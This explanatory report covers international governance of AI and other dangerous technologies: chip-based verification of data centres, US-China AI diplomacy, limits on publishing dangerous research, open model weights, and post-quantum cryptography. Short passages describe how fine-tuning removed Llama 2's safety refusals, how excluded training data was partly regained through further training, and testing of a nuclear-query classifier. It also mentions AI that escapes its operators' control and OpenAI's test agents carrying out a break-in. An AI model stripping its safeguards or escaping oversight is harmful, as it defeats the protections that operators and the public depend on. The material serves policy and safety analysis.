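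Other critics object that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled most risky nuclear technology in the 1950s. This difference matters less than it seems, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations. The government signs the agreement and then requires its companies to admit inspectors. It could do the same for data centres, provided it is willing to confront companies that it also regards as national assets.

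Since 2023, Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to help with weapons and the break-in by OpenAI's test agents have made serious harm from AI less hypothetical, though they don't show that AI could destroy humanity.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about denying AI to particular countries is persuasive, but it has less force against an agency that checks whether every large developer tests and secures its models. The agency would need to know where the largest clusters are and what they are used for, but it wouldn't need to keep chips away from anyone. Monitoring clusters is also difficult, though for different reasons than restricting chips.

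The critics prefer models closer to the standards body. Afina and Lewis suggest approval before release, as for medicines, and a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the UN has since created such a body, which presented a preliminary report in July 2026 and warned that protective measures were falling behind AI's capabilities. Horowitz and Kahn favour models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for a technology that almost every country uses.

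Röhrlich argues, against some of these objections, that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most crises over the spread of weapons were disputes about where the line was. India called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on the benefits of such explosions. Iran calls its enrichment programme peaceful, although it is the only country without a weapons programme to have enriched uranium to 60%, according to *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026).

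Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement. Röhrlich notes that several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading, and that governments eventually adopted the inspections they could accept rather than the most foolproof ones. This history is a good answer to the claim that AI is too general for any line to exist. It doesn't answer the objection about copying, because negotiators can't make software leave a trace even if they agree on a definition.

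### How inspectors might check a data centre

Mauricio Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that inspection should start with hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could check what the chips are doing without searching the world for software. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those arms-control inspectors have already managed. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would need to start an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

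Yonadav Shavit described one such method the same year in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including data and code. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to show where in the declared run each arose. They could then rerun a short stretch of training in a secure room and check whether the fingerprints matched, without taking the weights away.

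The number of chips inspectors would need to check depends on the size of the secret project. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, and testing any chip used in a forbidden training run would reveal the run. The three sizes below are the earlier estimates for a 100-day run after two years of slower or faster progress in algorithms.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Chips to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
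|---|---|
| 29,000 | about 100 |
| 800 | about 3,700 |
| 12 | about 220,000 |

Inspectors could detect the largest training run with a day's work but could not realistically detect the smallest. The calculation also covers only declared chips. If a government left a second data centre off the list, as Iraq did with nuclear sites, inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records or an informer to find it.

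In a 2025 report, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent verification methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They acknowledged that engineers had not yet built or tested much of the equipment.

Krawec asked which of the IAEA's existing tools could work for AI. The study covers 24 tools and rates each for technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, political support and time. Three of them show the range:

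- A public database of model releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments rates highly, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports by developers, for example on incidents and outside audits, get a medium rating. Companies already publish some of this and might publish more to avoid stricter laws.
- A confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because an agency with legal power would have to demand it.

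Public information can matter a great deal, as it did when outsiders exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, so the database could be useful even though it sounds like the least powerful of the three tools. But on its own, it gives analysts no declarations to check the information against. The IAEA can catch a false declaration because governments have to make one. An AI agency would need the hardware list for the same reason, but it is less likely to get that list soon than either of the other tools.

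China would have a particular reason to refuse, because an honest list would reveal any smuggled American chips in its data centres and so help the United States enforce its export controls. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty for chips already there.

### When inspectors are right and nothing follows

Miles Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but thinks people expect too much of it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (Brundage), written during the bombing of Iran, he says such an agency needs access to the largest data centres and credibility with all sides. The IAEA has a good deal of access and credibility in its own field, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, but the war still happened. Inspectors can establish what a government is doing, but other governments have to decide how to respond.

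Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extensive inspection, and other countries lifted sanctions. Negotiators aimed for a "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, of about a year so that others would have time to respond. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. Brundage thinks the agreement, had it survived, might have prevented the war.

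Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 weakened detection as well as the nuclear programme. Yamaguchi and Gambrell report that Iran has kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites since then. The IAEA believes the sites hold enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten weapons, but can't verify the amount. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. The day before, an Iranian spokesman had said that inspectors were not scheduled to visit the bombed sites.

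Detection also has gaps near the end of the process, which Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors can see a large enrichment plant but not a decision to build a weapon, and Allison and Herzog add that final assembly needs only a small laboratory. For AI, Brundage expects that tracking the ten largest data centres would be feasible, but tracking the top thousand would be much less so. Inspectors would also struggle to notice that a company had switched off a protective measure to speed up automated research. Such a change might take minutes, so a warning could come too late for any diplomacy. Brundage suggests that trusted AI auditors might help detect these changes, though nobody knows how well they would work.

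The Security Council would be a poor place to enforce rules on AI because the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, each have a veto. Baruch tried to remove the veto for this reason, and that was one of the reasons his plan failed.

An agreement between the two might therefore look more like the START treaties than the IAEA. Under the first START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors checked each other's missiles and watched the gates of certain missile factories around the clock. Neither side needed the Security Council, because each could stop reducing its weapons if the other cheated. But quarrels over other matters can end such inspections. Russia halted them in 2022 and suspended the latest treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could inspect the other to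 confirm it, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government is negotiating an inspection agency with powers like these. The United States and China took smaller steps at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel lets one government ask the other whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from an AI system out of control, but it gives neither a right to check the answer.

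The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports it both as a rule that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version could exclude a strike by a single drone. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even a clear version would be hard to inspect, because armies keep secret the software and procedures that determine whether a person approves a strike.

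Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

More governments have asked for AI oversight at the UN, but the most important one, the United States, has refused. On 21 September, a group of European and other leaders published a call to keep frontier AI under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 and the European Commission, and reports that the signatories want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. On 22 September, President Trump rejected any international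 scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, which is much less than the inspecting authority OpenAI's leaders described in 2023.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the most specific request in Barbados on 23 November. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also lists shared approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that lack the means to take part. Most of these are functions of the standards body in the table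 above. The deadline is shorter than the three and a half years between Eisenhower's speech and the founding of the IAEA, and Guterres's successor will have to press governments to meet it because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful. Governments with very different politics worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. Countries usually begin with narrow, practical measures and build larger institutions later, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety. The IAEA's history supports this, since its inspectors started with single reactors. But they gained wider powers only after Iraq had nearly built a nuclear bomb, and governments that agree on the dangers of AI may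 still refuse to let foreigners inspect their laboratories.

The Paris Call of 9 November is one of these narrow measures. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, its signatories promise to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first to sign. Two weeks later, French President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

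Macron also wants companies to accept these principles as a condition of selling in the signatories' markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar demand in November, saying that a country buying AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Nuclear inspection spread partly through conditions like these, but the sellers set them, and a country that wanted a reactor had to accept inspectors. Most of the governments behind the Paris Call are buyers of AI, so this condition works only if they are prepared to go without the best models.

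## Which dangerous knowledge to withhold and which to share

An inspector can weigh plutonium or count chips but can't check what people know. Scientists have sometimes tried to control dangerous knowledge themselves by not publishing it. Nuclear physicists tried this in 1939, biologists have argued about it since the 1970s, and Google tried a new version of it in 2026 with a method of attacking encryption.

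### Leo Szilard and the fission papers

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could set off a reaction that released two more, the reactions would multiply and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. British colleagues suspected he wanted money and found scientific secrecy alien, according to Physics Today (1976). MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, concludes that the patent did not hide the technology or interest the military.

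The idea of a nuclear chain reaction became much harder to keep secret in January 1939, when physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split. Only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years, but three more physicists then worked it out independently within about a week (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, to keep quiet. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, German officials met secretly and started a nuclear project. Grace concludes that the French paper led several powers to begin weapons programmes.

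Szilard was more successful after that. He stopped Fermi from publishing a finding that graphite, a cheap material, slows neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and no American paper corrected them. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on the idea behind the plutonium bomb.

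Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Luck also helped, since Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. A rival today could search the literature far more thoroughly.

Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the US government published an official account of the project. The second edition left out a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stall a reactor. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

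Ord thinks one of the most valuable secrets was that an atomic bomb was possible. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might fail, and the bombing of Hiroshima showed all of them that it could work.

### From Asilomar to the bird flu papers

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew, for example, whether bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could harm people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They lifted most of the pause and set containment rules matched to the estimated danger, including a requirement to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. They also advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

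At the Asilomar conference, which people often cite as a model for AI, scientists restricted experiments, not knowledge, and left deliberate misuse off the agenda. They also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because most of the laboratories depended on a few public funders that could make the recommendations conditions for grants, as NIH did in 1976.

The hardest dispute over publication began in 2011. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

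In December a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents replied that few countries could sequence viruses fast enough to use the information, while anyone could copy the method.

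The government might have settled this by sending the details only to people who needed them, but it couldn't set up a workable system, and Fouchier had already described the work at a conference. After seeing revised manuscripts, the panel voted in March 2012 to publish both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The panel had only poor options by the time it had to decide, and would have had far more choice before NIH paid for the experiments.

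### American rules on risky pathogens

US policy has since moved towards that earlier decision. A 2024 policy would have tightened the review of risky experiments from 6 May 2025, and research institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties, and told the White House to write a stricter policy. The White House missed its deadline that year, Reason (2025) reported.

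The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally released in July, bans federal funding for work that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one depends on what the research might cause. The bird flu experiments would probably fall under the ban.

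A new independent body must review any project that might produce one of the outcomes before an agency can fund it. A scientist who unexpectedly makes something more dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. One who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years. That rule addresses surprises like the mousepox virus of 2001, but it also gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid work close to what the rule covers.

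The policy is much weaker on publication, since it only suggests that journals consider extra review. It also can't ban privately funded work, because such a ban would need a new law.

Even scientists who want tighter rules find the policy's wording vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both comments appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 were still on hold in September. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

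Those projects can't restart until agencies publish detailed guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance, a deadline that passed in November, but the policy itself allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. A scientist with a paused project may therefore have waited over 20 months to learn whether the work is allowed.

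### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, many websites and many other systems. Software computes a user's public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. Ordinary computers can do this easily but can't work backwards to the secret number. A large quantum computer could find it using Shor's algorithm, and most of the computation would go into adding points.

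In March 2026 a team led by Google announced a way to add points on an elliptic curve using far fewer computing resources (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). The team estimated that an attack would take minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. It published the resource estimates but withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google consulted the US government and wanted to warn defenders without giving attackers a plan.

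Google's claim would have been hard to believe without evidence, and unfounded alarm can itself damage a cryptocurrency. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, if a program adds two secret numbers and gets 5, a proof can show that the program ran and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

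Google's secret was the circuit, and its program was a public checker, which worked in four steps:

- It computed a digital fingerprint of the circuit.
- It used the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 random test additions, so that Google couldn't pick easy ones.
- It simulated the circuit on every test and compared the answers with the correct ones.
- It counted the qubits and the costliest operations, called Toffoli gates, and stopped with an error if the circuit exceeded the stated limits.

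Software then produced a short certificate showing that the checker had finished without an error. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁹.

The certificate covers less than the headline claim. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the certificate proves the resources needed for one point addition, not for a whole attack, and does not show whether anyone can build the machine. A full attack uses 28 additions. If each failed 1% of the time and the errors simply added up, the attack could fail 28% of the time, which would hardly matter to an attacker who could run it again.

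### A forged proof and an open copy

Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm exploited flaws in the checker and had made no quantum discovery. The checker accepted invalid operation codes, and the right one made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, which let the firm erase a qubit in a way that quantum mechanics forbids. The forged proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit behind it used almost 6 million Toffoli gates and couldn't have run on a quantum computer.

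Google repaired the checker and issued a revised paper in mid-April. Google's own circuits had not relied on the flaws, but for two weeks anyone who trusted the certificate was relying on some faulty code, and nothing in the mathematics revealed this.

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits, along with the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer gates.

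An open contest called ECDSA.Fail then further reduced the computing resources needed. More than 100 people and their AI agents submitted improved circuits, which a program checked automatically. By 26 July the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score less than half of Google's (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). However, the task was easier than a real attack because the contest supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. In a real attack the quantum computer has to look that point up in a table, and a version that could do so had a score about a third below Google's.

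Published figures for these circuits seem to conflict, mostly because some describe one addition and others a whole attack. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, for example, gives about 1,175 qubits and 2.6 million gates as the cost of breaking the encryption, but those numbers describe a single addition. For Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits, the conversion is:

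gates for a full attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 196,608 for table lookups)

| Circuit | Qubits for one addition | Gates for one addition | Gates for a full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |
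| Contest, July, with lookups | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 47 million |
| Contest, September, with lookups | 1,419 | 1.4 million | 38 million |

Google rounds its totals up to 90 and 70 million. A full attack with Google's circuits or Schrottenloher's needs 16 more qubits. The last row comes from *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* by Long, Pender and colleagues (2026). They found no failures in 100,000 tests of that circuit but warn that the groups count resources differently. They also tested only single additions, so the last two totals are rough. Qubit counts mean little on their own, since one contest entry needed only 825 qubits but used 489 million gates for a single addition.

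### What two months of secrecy bought

The secrecy seems to have achieved very little. No machine that existed in April or May could have run the circuits. Hiding them would have protected people only if the secrecy had lasted until such a machine existed, or until most users had changed their encryption, which will take years.

Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, didn't expect the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explains that his team had already published the key idea in a paper on a different algorithm, and that Schrottenloher "put two and two together". He adds that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

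Babbush and colleagues had a reasonable argument for waiting, since security researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and more time when the repair is hard. But this embargo had no end date, and the most likely first owners of a code-breaking machine are governments and large companies, which can hire people as able as Schrottenloher. The resource estimate, which Google published anyway, was what warned people. In Ord's terms, Google deliberately revealed the fact of feasibility because defenders needed it too.

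Openness also helped people further reduce the resources the attack needs, because contestants adopted the central method behind their best circuits only after Schrottenloher had published his version. That drawback is probably acceptable while no machine can run the attack and defenders need accurate estimates. It would be much harder to justify if such a machine already existed.

### AI weights that nobody can recall

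Someone who downloads the weights of a dangerous AI model can use them the same day on rented chips. Using a paper on bird flu still takes a skilled reader and a laboratory, but a model can do part of the reader's work. A developer can't get weights back after releasing them, just as it couldn't if they were stolen, and retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests is cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

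Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely, hospitals run it without sending patients' data elsewhere, and smaller companies build on it. The important question is how much more danger a release creates, given what people can already get.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous others could make them. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, so the company went ahead with the release. This is a much better test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses dangerous requests, though outsiders may later find stronger training methods.

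A developer can also delay release. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for spam and fake news. Like Google's circuits, GPT-2 did not stay exclusive for long. Two graduate students published a copy of similar size in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Frontier models now cost far more to copy, so a delay could last longer. In the meantime, the developer can offer the model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and withdraw it if necessary.

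### Leaving dangerous material out

A model can't easily reveal dangerous knowledge that was left out of its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material about biological threats. The models did about as well as others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, holding up over ten times longer than models protected only after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so this protection is weaker for a model that can search the internet.

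The same approach seems easier to undo in models trained on DNA than in models trained on text. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, which it released openly in 2025. Other researchers then trained the model further on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it regained some of the missing ability. Virus genomes are public, and 110 of them are a small dataset. Leaving data out makes misuse harder, but it doesn't guarantee that a biology model's weights are safe to publish.

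Another option is to share the dangerous part only with approved people, which the US government failed to arrange for the bird flu papers. In 2025 *Science* published the Microsoft-led study of redesigned toxins under such an arrangement, in which a non-profit biosecurity organisation holds the sensitive data and checks each person who asks for it. Anthropic similarly has two versions of Mythos 5.1, one with looser protections for vetted users. Somebody has to do the vetting, however, and a well-known university will qualify more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country.

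American pathogen policy mostly leaves these choices to developers. The July 2026 rules don't ban purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. They do apply once a scientist proposes to make the designed agent.

### A filter for nuclear questions

AI companies don't know exactly which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because governments classify them and officials can't hand over a list. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude and then gave Anthropic a set of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about power stations, medicine or history.

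Anthropic used these signs to build a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and reported the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

Judging by those three figures, about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all nuclear questions in real use are innocent. A few hundred prompts would include only about a hundred harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among those, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million innocent conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms once it used the classifier on real conversations, after news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. It reduced them by having a model review related conversations together.

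Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, doubts that the tests show much. If Claude never learned sensitive nuclear details, its failure to reveal them doesn't prove that the protections work. Her objection is sound, but the partnership still let officials pass on what to watch for without publishing the secrets, and other companies can use the same approach.

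### Helping a rival to be safe

Some knowledge is more dangerous when only one side has it. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that require a code to arm the weapon. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it.

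The United States was later less willing to share lock technology. It turned down a Chinese request in the 1990s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons, but not the most advanced American locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons. In Russia, by contrast, American scientists spent years in the 1990s working with their former rivals to protect nuclear material.

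The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that political relations don't fully explain the pattern and that the technology matters too. Officials could describe an early lock in general terms without revealing how a bomb worked. Engineers built later locks deep into the weapon, so explaining them properly meant discussing its design. Advanced safety methods also depend on know-how that people pass on by working together, which requires much more trust.

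Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, but Ding's distinction is useful for AI. Companies can publish some safety knowledge at little risk, such as a way to test whether a model hides its reasoning. Other safety knowledge reveals how a company trains its models. Some also makes models more profitable. For example, a better monitor lets a company leave an AI agent working alone for longer, so sharing that monitor with a rival may speed up the race as well as make it safer.

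Rivals can sometimes help each other without handing over secrets. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Each gave the other access through its usual interface with some protections relaxed, so neither had to share its weights. Cooperation between American and Chinese developers would be harder. A Chinese company would probably refuse to install an American monitoring program, for the reason that worried Pakistan, but it could build its own from a published description, as Soviet engineers could build their own locks.

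## Replacing vulnerable encryption before quantum computers can break it

Google's circuits stayed secret for only two months, so defenders can't count on attack methods remaining hidden. The lasting protection is to replace the encryption that a quantum computer could break. Cryptographers are replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. This is the most developed protective practice in quantum technology, and engineers are installing the new cryptography before anyone has built a quantum computer that can break the old encryption.

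### Why recorded messages are already at risk

When a phone connects to a bank, public-key cryptography lets the two computers agree on a secret key over a public network and lets the phone check a digital signature showing that the bank is genuine. The computers then use the secret key with a different kind of cipher, usually AES, to encrypt the data.

Shor's algorithm would break both uses of public-key cryptography, but AES is much safer. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* explains that the best known quantum attack on a 128-bit AES key needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, one after another. At one step per microsecond, that would take about 585,000 years. Sharing the work among 100 machines would make the attack only ten times faster.

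An eavesdropper who records a connection today captures the key agreement along with the encrypted data. With a quantum computer, they could later work out the key and read everything. Changing the encryption after the recording is made doesn't protect it. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until a quantum computer exists, and the forgery will be useless if everyone has stopped accepting the old method by then.

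Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gives a rule for deciding when to worry. X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and Z is the number of years until a capable machine exists. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years after they are sent, replacing its encryption takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 8 years. The last records sent under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15 but become readable in year 8, so they are exposed for 7 years (10 + 5 − 8). Even a record sent today is readable for the last 2 of its 10 years. To avoid all exposure, the hospital would have had to finish the replacement two years ago. It can still reduce the damage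 by converting its most sensitive connections first.

For most signatures X is close to zero, so the hospital only has to finish the replacement before the quantum computer arrives, and it has three years to spare. If the computer arrived in four years instead of eight, the hospital would spend a year unable to tell genuine software updates from forged ones. Mosca warns that there would be no quick fix, and that rushing the replacement produces systems with new weaknesses.

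Nobody knows Z, but in the survey Membrey cites, from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts also put the chance of a code-breaking machine within fifteen years at 51–70%. If they are right, a secret sent today that must last fifteen years is more likely than not to be exposed, provided someone has recorded it.

### An open competition to find replacements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacement algorithms in 2016. Anyone could submit an algorithm or try to break one. NIST had chosen its earlier encryption standard, AES, in the same way, from a Belgian design. Goldberg and Voci, who work for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, note in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that most of the cryptographers who created the new contest's main winner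 were European. An open contest makes it easier for other countries to trust an American standard, which matters because both ends of a connection must use the same method.

NIST published three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM hides a secret in a large set of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. A computer could easily solve the equations if the answers were exact, but nobody has found an efficient way to solve them with the errors, even on a quantum computer. Mathematicians can restate this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

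No one has proved that these problems are hard. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattices, so a single mathematical breakthrough could break both. NIST has therefore sought diversity, as reactor designers do to guard against common-cause failures. SLH-DSA depends on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, and in March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a second method for agreeing on keys. It also opened another contest for signatures. According to NIST (2025), it mainly wanted schemes without structured lattices, and a new lattice scheme would have to perform much better than the existing ones or offer substantially more security.

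### Deadlines and progress

President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set dates for federal agencies to replace vulnerable encryption. Several large companies have set themselves earlier dates, including Google (*Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*) and Cloudflare (2026).

| Who | What must change | By |
|---|---|---|
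| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems, including signatures | 2029 |
| US agencies' most sensitive systems | Key agreement | End of 2030 |
| US federal contractors (proposed rule) | Compliance with NIST's standards | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' most sensitive systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| US national security systems | Separate schedule run by the National Security Agency | 2030 to 2033 |

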